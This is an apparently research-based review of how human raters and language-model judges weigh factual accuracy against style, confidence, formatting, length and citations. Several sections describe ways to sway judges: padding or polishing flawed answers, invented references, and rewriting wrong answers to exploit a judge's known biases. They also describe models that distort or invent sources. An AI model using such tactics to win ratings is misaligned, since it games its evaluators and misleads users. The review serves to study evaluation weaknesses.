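Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, put a claim check directly into a regression on preferences. Their dataset has 1.3 million pairs of answers to questions that call for an explanation, each with a label for the answer people preferred. The labels come from votes on Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, from Chatbot Arena, and from the collection that Xu and colleagues had released. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, the team scored every answer on nine features, using VeriScore for factuality. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model behind chatbot leaderboards:

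P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D is the sum of A's leads over B on the nine features, each multiplied by that feature's weight. A positive weight means that people tend to choose the answer with the higher score on that feature.

| Feature | Weight | How the team scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 | Prompted language model |
| Completeness | 0.407 | Prompted language model |
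| Conciseness | 0.175 | Share of content words |
| Use of examples | 0.121 | Prompted language model |
| Fluency | 0.092 | Prompted language model |
| Factuality | 0.052 | VeriScore |
| Specificity | 0.042 | Trained classifier |
| Grammar | −0.038 | Grammar checker |
| Relevance | −0.308 | Prompted language model |

The size of the factuality effect depends on the scale, which the paper leaves unclear. Its list of features gives factuality a range of 0 to 1, but the text says the team rescaled continuous scores to run from 1 to 5. Suppose two answers are equal on every feature and both have the lowest possible factuality score, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them rises to the highest score, its chance becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.052)), or about 51%, on a 0-to-1 scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, the lead is four points, D is about 0.21, and the chance rises to about 55%.

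Real pairs of answers seldom differ that much. If VeriScore rates 90% of the claims in one answer as supported and 70% in the other, the more accurate answer has a 50.3% chance of being preferred on the first scale and 51% on the second. A one-point advantage in coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5, raises the chance to 64%.

On pairs it hadn't seen, the regression picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o as a judge. Taken at face value, these results mean that people choose the clearer and fuller answer and hardly care whether its claims are true.

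### What the regression could be hiding

There are good reasons not to interpret the weights literally. The weight for relevance is clearly negative, yet people surely don't prefer answers that miss the point. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers scored well on relevance but lost anyway. Another possible explanation is that the same sort of prompted model scored coherence, completeness and relevance, so the three scores may largely rise and fall together. If two features always rose and fell by the same amount, weights of 0.3 and 0.0 would predict exactly the same choices as 0.6 and −0.3, so the data could determine only the sum of the two weights.

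The effect of factuality could be understated in the same way. The completeness prompt told the model to consider whether an answer "accurately captures the main points", so an answer that got its main point wrong may have lost marks for completeness. Any effect of that error on people's choices could then be attributed to completeness instead of factuality. The paper gives no standard errors, so it is also hard to tell whether 0.052 differs reliably from zero or from 0.15.

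VeriScore's mistakes lower the estimated weight further. In a regression with one feature, random error in that feature shrinks its weight roughly in proportion to the share of the variation that is error. If half of the variation in the VeriScore difference between two answers were noise, the true weight would be about twice the estimate, and an answer scoring 5 would have about a 60% chance of beating one scoring 1. The noise may be that high here because all the questions call for explanations, which are hard for claim checks to score.

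About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody was asked to compare two answers, so the preference labels are inferred from votes. According to the card Stanford published with an earlier version of this vote data, comment A is preferred to comment B if A was posted later but has the higher score, since A had less time to collect votes. The card describes these preferences as reflecting helpfulness, but voters may also have rewarded a joke or an opinion they shared, and many probably didn't read both comments. People also wrote these answers, so most of the evidence behind the 0.052 comes from human-written rather than AI-generated text.

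When two answers are about equally accurate, people have to choose between them on other grounds, so such pairs provide little evidence of how a large difference in accuracy would affect their choice. A narrow range of differences makes the estimated weight of accuracy in the regression less certain, although it doesn't by itself bias the estimate. It also makes the noise in VeriScore larger relative to the real differences.

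Given these faults, the true weight could easily be two or three times as large. Even a tripled weight would give an answer rated 5 for accuracy only a 65% chance of beating one rated 1. The same gap in coherence gives a 91% chance, though that figure is also uncertain because coherence overlaps with the other features. The QAFactEval result, which uses different labels and a different score, points the same way. The low weight is therefore probably not just an accident of one dataset, although 0.052 is a poor estimate of its size.

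### Data in which correctness matters more

Other studies of existing preferences also rank correctness among the most important factors. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) analyzed two sets of human preferences between models' explanations of their answers. It used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its input features. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors of which explanation people preferred. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the more correct answer matched the dataset's preferred one more than half the time in all 17 datasets. Style was far less consistent, with the wordier answer matching the preferred one 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

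These results don't necessarily contradict the low weight for VeriScore, because correctness and factual precision are different measurements. A wrong number makes the solution to an equation useless, but one wrong date among 30 claims about why the Roman Empire fell may matter very little to the reader. VeriScore would count the date as one unsupported claim, and it might find no claim at all in the algebra. The labels in *JudgeProfile* also measure different things from one dataset to another, so they aren't all evidence of what readers like.

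Readers may also penalize errors more when they have something to check them against. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) compared what people and models reward in three tasks. For questions about a given document, people preferred answers without invented content. In summaries, they disliked words that hadn't appeared in the original. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave most weight to length in all three tasks.

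Factual accuracy and overall quality are most strongly linked when the same person judges both. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, cites earlier work in which a person's rating of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their rating of its overall quality. Raters may care about little besides correctness, but given the swapped-answer test, it is at least as plausible that they assume an answer is correct because they like it. We can't tell from ratings alone which judgment comes first.

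### Missing errors, minding them and meeting them

Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't notice them, don't mind them, or because the answers they see seldom contain any. The first two explanations are hard to separate in a regression. Suppose one rater in five notices an error and takes off two points on a five-point scale. The average deduction is 0.4 points, the same as if every rater noticed the error and took off 0.4. Better checking would help only if raters were missing errors.

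The evidence that people don't notice errors is the most direct. In Hosking and colleagues' second round, the workers' job was to find errors, but they marked factual errors in only about a fifth as many texts as the researchers did. Xu and colleagues' results bear more on whether people mind errors. Their experts could recognize errors and were asked about them on the form, but ease of understanding still decided more of their choices than accuracy did. The regression by Jahan and colleagues can't distinguish between the explanations because it doesn't include data on what the voters noticed.

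People say that factual errors matter to them. The evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which crowdworkers described what they wanted from AI, then talked to several models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read what 1,500 participants had written when asked to tell an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value was requested by even 25%. Participants also rated the importance of seven qualities out of 100. Being "factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind being helpful and relevant at 89.6.

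The ratings they then gave were linked to other features of the replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the replies, comparing only those to the same message. Of the features measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, and a closer match to the wording of the prompt with 3.7. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, but this impression had almost no connection with the replies' density of names and numbers, which the researchers used as a stand-in for factual content.

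This doesn't show that length fooled participants, because the survey item combined "factual" and "informative", and a longer reply often is more informative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did not check any facts, so they can't say whether the longer replies were less accurate. They did find that people who said they cared more about a given quality tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. Raters may well reward accuracy as they perceive it, but their ability to check facts limits how well they can judge it.

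Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked facts in only 50 PRISM conversations, spending at most 30 minutes on each claim. In most of the conversations, people asked for recipes or places to visit, or discussed emotions, politics and morals, rather than facts. The researchers found just 12 responses with factual claims, which supports the idea that raters seldom have an error to react to. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

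Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the models date from 2023. But the conversations show how much depends on the person reading, which no regression on ratings can show. One user knew a great deal about Italian comics and kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. That user cared about truth and paid attention to the facts, but a low rating from them would still count against an accurate answer.

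## Experiments that change tone, format or references

To find out whether raters overlook errors or forgive them, experimenters can change how an answer is presented, for example by making it sound more confident or adding headings, extra words or a reference. Such a change can raise a rating in two ways. Raters may simply like the new style, or the style may make them less likely to notice an error. A simple formula separates the two:

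rating = q + a·s − d(s)·c

Here s is 1 for the styled version and 0 for the plain one, a is the number of points the style adds by itself, and q covers everything else about the answer. If the answer contains an error, d(s) is the chance that a rater notices it, and c is the number of points the rater deducts after noticing it. Without an error, the last term disappears, so the styled version gains a. With an error, it gains a + (d(0) − d(1))·c. A study that rates only faulty answers therefore measures only the sum of the two effects.

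### Confident answers

In their second round, Hosking and colleagues had five language models write 1,500 texts. Hidden instructions told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unsure, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use complex language like an expert. Some texts were written without these instructions. Separate groups of workers again rated quality and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each text was. Because an instruction might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of texts marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

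| Hidden instruction | Marked by workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive texts as cautious ones, but the workers marked errors in less than a third as many. If every mark by a worker was correct, workers caught 57% of the faulty cautious texts and only 9% of the faulty assertive ones. With about 60 texts per instruction, the researchers' 24.6% for assertive texts is around 14 texts and their 12.5% for cautious texts is around six, so chance could explain much of that difference. But even if assertive and cautious texts were wrong equally often, the workers' marks would still mean that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice.

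A confident tone seems to hide other faults too. Workers marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive texts, whereas the researchers found it in 10.5%. Without a style instruction, workers marked it in 3.2% and the researchers in 5.1%. Readers can spot repetition without outside knowledge, so a confident tone may make them less critical in general. However, the 10.5% is again only about six texts.

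The evidence that a confident tone alone raises ratings is weaker. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Different people rated quality and style, so these correlations don't come from raters who liked a text and scored everything about it high. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead, an answer that deserves a low rating whatever its tone.

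The researchers found errors in the assertive texts at least as often as in the rest, so their marks don't support raters who took confidence as a sign of quality. They give slight support to raters who took complexity as one, with errors in 18.6% of the complex texts and 25.0% of the simple ones, or about 11 texts against 15. Outside the experiment, both confidence and technical language are often real signs of quality, since people who know a subject tend to show both. Cautious texts contained the fewest errors, but Hosking and colleagues note that they also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual statements, so each statement wasn't necessarily more reliable.

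However, this test somewhat understates how useful confidence can be for judging accuracy, because the models were instructed to sound sure or unsure, and their tone carried no information about what they knew. In ordinary use, tone would be a useful guide to accuracy if a model hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. Developers have little reason to build such a model if raters reward confidence regardless of accuracy.

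Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. The comparison can't show that the training method caused this difference, because Cohere also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method, and the two models differ in size and data. It does show that a model can get good ratings while sounding less assertive.

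### The same content with headings and bullet points

Researchers can test whether style alone adds points by giving judges two answers with the same content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five model judges and pairs of answers that differed only in format. One version used markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points in chatbots, and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose.

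The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.10 for GPT-4o. Swapping the order of two identical answers had almost no effect on any judge, with scores of at most 0.04.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few judgements, 57% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Readers may well like formatting a little, but this sample gives no evidence that they like it as much as those four models do.

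Longer wording had less consistent effects. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer version, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. When one answer was cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even the judges that did not favour padding usually chose a longer answer when it was better.

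### Invented references and emotional language

References can also make an answer look reliable. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated tests from CALM, an earlier catalogue of biases in model judges, on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. The newer judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

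Each test starts with a pair of answers, one of which is labelled as better. The researchers changed one of the answers and recorded how much more or less often the judge then chose it. For the reference test, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address or a quotation and added it to an answer. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Change to one answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
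|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −14 to −36 |
| Invented reference on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −32 to −39 |
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −1 to −4 |
| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −10 to −19 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −1 to −4 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −55 to −77 |

Invented references made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, but made all the newer judges less likely to choose it. The newer judges' reaction could be good judgement rather than bias, since some of the references were absurd, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela comments on a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real sources could show whether the newer judges are right to react this way.

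The table also shows that a judge's measured accuracy can depend on which answer the researchers change. A judge that penalizes references looks more accurate when the reference is added to the worse answer and less accurate when it is added to the better one. In the original catalogue, invented references and padding were added to the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes them would have seemed robust.

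Emotional tone had the largest effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a judge that considers helpfulness could reasonably mark down. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, so the judges weren't choosing a false answer over a true one.

The format, reference and tone tests measure how many points style adds or takes away by itself. None of the tests included planted factual errors, so they can't show whether a polished answer makes a model judge less likely to notice an error.

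### Planting errors in the answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) is an early study with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them by hand. The versions included correct answers, answers with minor or major factual errors, and correct answers in poor English, each at about 100 and about 50 words. The major errors weren't subtle. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

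Crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude 1 then chose between pairs of answers. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which have the same form as Bradley-Terry scores but a different scale. A lead of r points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−r/400)), counting ties as half a win.

| Judges | Correct, long | Correct, short | Major errors, long | Major errors, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
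| Crowdworkers | 1091 | 970 | 1025 | 937 |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 892 | 832 |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 861 | 710 |
| Claude 1 | 1320 | 1052 | 979 | 782 |

Crowdworkers rated long correct answers only 66 points above long answers with major errors, which corresponds to a 59% win rate. They even preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones 58% of the time. Experts, however, preferred the short correct answers about 69% of the time. The expert ratings are less certain because they come from only 200 comparisons, compared with 5,280 for the crowdworkers.

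The study has correct and faulty answers at both lengths, so its results can separate the two effects in the formula, at least for length. Among correct answers, the longer version scored 121 points higher with crowdworkers, 133 with experts, 386 with GPT-4 and 268 with Claude. Major errors lowered the scores of long answers more than those of short ones with all four kinds of judge, which is the opposite of what would happen if length hid errors. The drop was 66 points for long answers and 33 for short ones with crowdworkers, and 621 and 386 with GPT-4. With about three minor errors instead of major ones, there was no consistent difference. Length therefore added points without hiding major errors, although even the long answers were only about 100 words, and a wrong figure is easier to miss in a report of several pages.

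GPT-4 also sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, even when it pointed out those errors in explaining its choice. In those cases it gave other qualities more weight. It rated the long answers with major errors (861) above long correct answers with bad grammar (771), while the experts clearly ranked them the other way around.

Later tests found that judges often did not lower an answer's score for a planted error. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Claude 3 Opus lowered its score for only 10 of 68 answers with an incorrect fact, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 15. When the researchers damaged an answer's coherence, Claude lowered its score for 72 of 91 answers and Gemini for 83. This is consistent with the large weight on coherence in the regression on human preferences, although disrupting an answer's flow may be a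 bigger change than altering one fact.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted increasing amounts of factual error into long answers. Scores from prompted model judges tracked the amount of error less closely than scores from more explicit checking methods.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted errors in one of two long factual answers to the same question. GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors 63% of the time when simply told to pick the better text, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 78% with the ArenaHard benchmark's longer prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first. GPT-4o therefore already had the knowledge to catch many of the errors it missed or ignored under the simple instruction. Three human annotators picked the right answer in 77% of the cases where they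 chose one, but they called a tie 18% of the time, so they were right in about 63% of all judgements.

### Polishing and padding the wrong answer

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined planted flaws with changes in style. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers to exam and quiz questions into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each. A flaw could be an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges compared the two versions in plain wording, in polished wording, and with the flawed version padded to about twice its length.

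Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so Li and colleagues concentrated on 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. On the pairs with invented facts, accuracy ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low figures are partly due to this selection, since a judge's own mistakes could put a pair in the set. On another difficult set, which the researchers built without using the judges' mistakes, the same two models scored lowest and highest, at 26.9% and 80.8%.

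Style strongly affected some judges. Llama 3.3 70B judged both the plain and polished versions correctly for 73.9% of the difficult pairs, but both the plain and padded versions correctly for only 32.2%. If both figures cover the same pairs, Llama was right about the plain version of at least 73.9% of them, so padding the flawed answer turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in at least 41.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both measures. Because Li and colleagues padded only the flawed answer, the result combines both effects in the formula. Llama may have missed the flaw among the extra words, or noticed it and still preferred the longer text.

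Every judge had trouble noticing missing qualifications. On 30 pairs in the separately built set where one answer left out a qualification, five of the seven judges chose the complete answer less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Claim checks also fail to detect omissions, so combining them with a judge wouldn't reliably catch the problem.

Rewriting an answer to exploit a judge's weaknesses has a stronger effect than ordinary polishing. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model look for biases in a judge's explanations of its mistakes, such as a preference for unusual information, and then rewrite wrong answers to appeal to those biases. The rewrites raised the error rates of seven small open models by 6.9 percentage points on average. On a harder test that the team built the same way and checked by hand, four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.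 The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and the team deliberately made the wrong answers tempting, so the results don't show how often judges fail on ordinary text. But they suggest what could happen if a developer trains a model to please a judge with these weaknesses.

### Attempts to reduce the effect of style

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge not to let length influence its decision, but the 2026 judges still chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded. On ArenaHard, Findeis and colleagues found that a different prompt can help a lot, but it changed how the judge worked instead of only telling it what to disregard.

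Soumik compared several remedies by how often the judges agreed with human preferences. The most successful one combined a list of criteria, step-by-step reasoning and a second comparison in reverse order, with a tie declared if the two verdicts differed. It raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. However, higher agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge's style bias is smaller, because style can sway people too.

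Consistency is an even weaker test, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges write their own criteria before comparing answers. This reduced contradictions between a judge's two verdicts on the same pair by 16.1%, and contradictions across a whole set of answers by 11.0%.

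Wu and Aji scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This clearly improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowdworkers'. That fits with Hosking and colleagues' finding that workers missed most factual errors even when asked about them in a separate question. A separate accuracy score can stop good writing from outweighing an error only if the rater notices the error.

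Lai and colleagues instead trained models on examples of the biases they had found, which reduced the models' bias when judging. This training only covers biases that someone has already found, and they kept finding new ones with their method.

Other remedies give the judge something to check the answer against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges with and without the source text behind an answer. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. In each condition, the best and worst judges differed by only about 0.02, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

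One example shows that a cautious tone can hide an error just as a confident one can. Asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

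A reference answer helps judges less reliably than the source does. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped for questions with a single right answer. For news summaries, a correct reference summary didn't help judges who saw it without the article. When judges saw it alongside the article, it undid 82% of the article's improvement to precision, the share of a judge's complaints that point to a real error. This is probably because there are many good ways to summarize an article, so a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. The same applies to biographies, explanations and most other long answers.

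References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that annotators considered correct but that had been labeled wrong based on reference answers. Model judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

If there is no source text, the judge can search for evidence. Findeis and colleagues added a version of the SAFE claim checker to their judges and passed its results to the model that made the final choice. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the planted errors from 63% to 81% with the simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the ArenaHard prompt. Even with search, the judges chose the answer with planted errors about one time in five.

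## Votes on answers that cite sources

When an answer cites sources, readers who doubt a claim can open the cited page, and researchers can check the claim against that page instead of searching the web. If people reward factual support at all, it should be easiest to see in their ratings of such answers. Most studies of these ratings are observational, comparing people's preferences with the quality of the citations that search-backed systems gave.

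### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and citation precision in an audit of four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers rated how fluent and helpful each answer was before judging whether the cited pages supported it.

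On five-point scales, the answers averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for helpfulness. But their citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements (citation recall), and only 74.5% of the citations supported the statement beside them (citation precision). The last column of the table gives BLEU, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the passages that support it.

| System | Helpfulness | Citation precision | Citation recall | Shared wording (BLEU) |
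|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

Helpfulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. A sentence copied from a cited page is almost always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. A system that departs further from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but with less support from those sources.

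The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The four system averages in the table reproduce the −0.96 correlation, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would give one at least that strong about one time in 25. The highest and lowest helpfulness scores differ by only 0.28 points. NeevaAI also returned no answer for 23% of the queries, so its averages cover a different set of queries. For citation recall, the same table gives a correlation of about −0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero with only four systems. The 0.80 correlation between copying and precision also comes from four averages, and Perplexity copied least but had the second-highest precision.

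Comparing types of question instead of systems reverses the pattern. On Google queries that a Wikipedia passage could answer, helpfulness averaged 4.59 and citation precision 76.1%. Both were lower, at 4.43 and 72.3%, on the essay questions, debates and other queries outside the Google set. Easy questions probably lead to answers that are both more useful and better supported. The −0.96 correlation across systems therefore doesn't establish that a reader with two answers to the same question will tend to prefer the one with worse citations.

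YouChat's citations fully supported about one statement in nine, yet it had the highest helpfulness rating. The crowdworkers gave that rating before they judged the citations, so it reflects how the answers look to someone who hasn't checked them.

Citation errors are still common. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten newer models and had a language model judge 761,495 of their citations. It rated 30.6% as distorting the source and 27.1% as relying on an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations but chose an unsuitable one in 8.0%, while Claude Haiku's figures were 12.3% and 30.1%. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system.

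Other definitions and questions give much lower rates. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), unfaithful citations appeared 6.4% of the time when models relied on search-result snippets alone and 2.3% when they opened pages and used what they found. Readers still have good reason to check citations, because 27 of the 33 unfaithful ones on the study's open questions with sources belonged to out-of-date answers.

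### Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on search-backed answers through a separate tab of the Chatbot Arena website. Between March and May 2025, users cast 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models. The answers had clickable references, and users could ask anything. They asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of the prompts, and for analysis, recommendations, instructions or other help in the rest.

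To find out whether voters respond to the quality of citations, the researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request.

1. A Gemini model listed the claims in each answer together with the web address cited for each.
2. The researchers downloaded the pages, over 20,000 in all.
3. The model labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.
4. The researchers counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added A's lead over B in each count to a Bradley-Terry model.

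A's chance of winning is again 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), this time with

D = ξ(A) − ξ(B) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Here ξ(A) and ξ(B) are the strengths of the two systems, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are A's rescaled leads in supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations. A positive β means that a system wins more often than usual when its answer has more citations of that kind than its opponent's. The equation already includes each system's strength, so this is not just a sign that better systems cite more.

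The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is common in such models, an answer with a one-unit lead in either kind beats an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because there were too few to measure it.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be swayed by the mere presence of references. They call their analysis purely correlational because they didn't vary the citations in the answers users voted on. They acknowledge that an answer with more citations may also be more accurate or more comprehensive.

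Length is another possible explanation. Longer answers won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, and the description of the citation model doesn't mention any adjustment for length. A longer answer makes more claims, so it usually has more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones. If voters cared only about length, the coefficients for both kinds of citation would still be positive.

The coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 may also be further apart than they look. With about 800 votes, each has a standard error of at least 0.07 if the features are measured in standard deviations, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Supporting citations could therefore have nearly twice the effect on votes that irrelevant ones have. But the data make it unlikely that irrelevant citations lose an answer votes on this site.

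The researchers inspected cases labeled "irrelevant" and found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond the cited page. In the last two kinds of case, a voter who opened the page might have found it on topic and been satisfied.

Some preferences that look superficial may be sensible. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, with a coefficient of −0.071. In one example, a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports pages.

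Another comparison suggests that voters respond to what a search adds to the text as well as to the references. The team entered the same Gemini model in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without search, and hid the inline citations. Over all requests, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 wins for search and 156 for no search. On requests for a specific fact, however, voters significantly preferred the version with search.

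Accuracy on short questions explains little of the Search Arena ranking. One Perplexity model answered 91.8% of a sample of SimpleQA questions correctly and won 66.6% of its contests, while a small GPT-4o model with search answered 91.2% correctly and won 29.3%. Voters must have been choosing on other grounds, possibly including accuracy on harder questions that SimpleQA doesn't measure.

### Experiments that add references

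Randomized experiments can show whether references themselves change people's opinion of an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Only some participants saw references, and the researchers randomly varied whether those references were valid or were broken, invalid or made up.

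References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the validity of the references made no difference. The increase was larger among people with less education. The experimenters added the references independently of the answer's text, so extra length or better content can't explain the increase.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions each. GPT-4 replied in at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were search results that matched the reply, and for others they were links from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with matching ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, probably because a link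 from somebody else's question can look out of place at a glance, while an invented reference can look right.

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants checked citations, which they did in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Pointing the mouse at a citation displayed its web address, so these checks may have involved only reading the address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

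The two experiments show that references can make an answer more convincing whether or not the references support it, an effect that Miroyan and colleagues suspected but couldn't test. However, neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers, and someone can trust an answer without preferring it.

### Researchers as voters

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. For each question, the site retrieved up to 30 passages from papers and gave the same passages to two models. Another model then converted both answers to plain text with the same citation format to reduce differences in style.

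The votes were fairly consistent. A second expert in a similar field made the same choice 82% of the time, and researchers who saw the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time.

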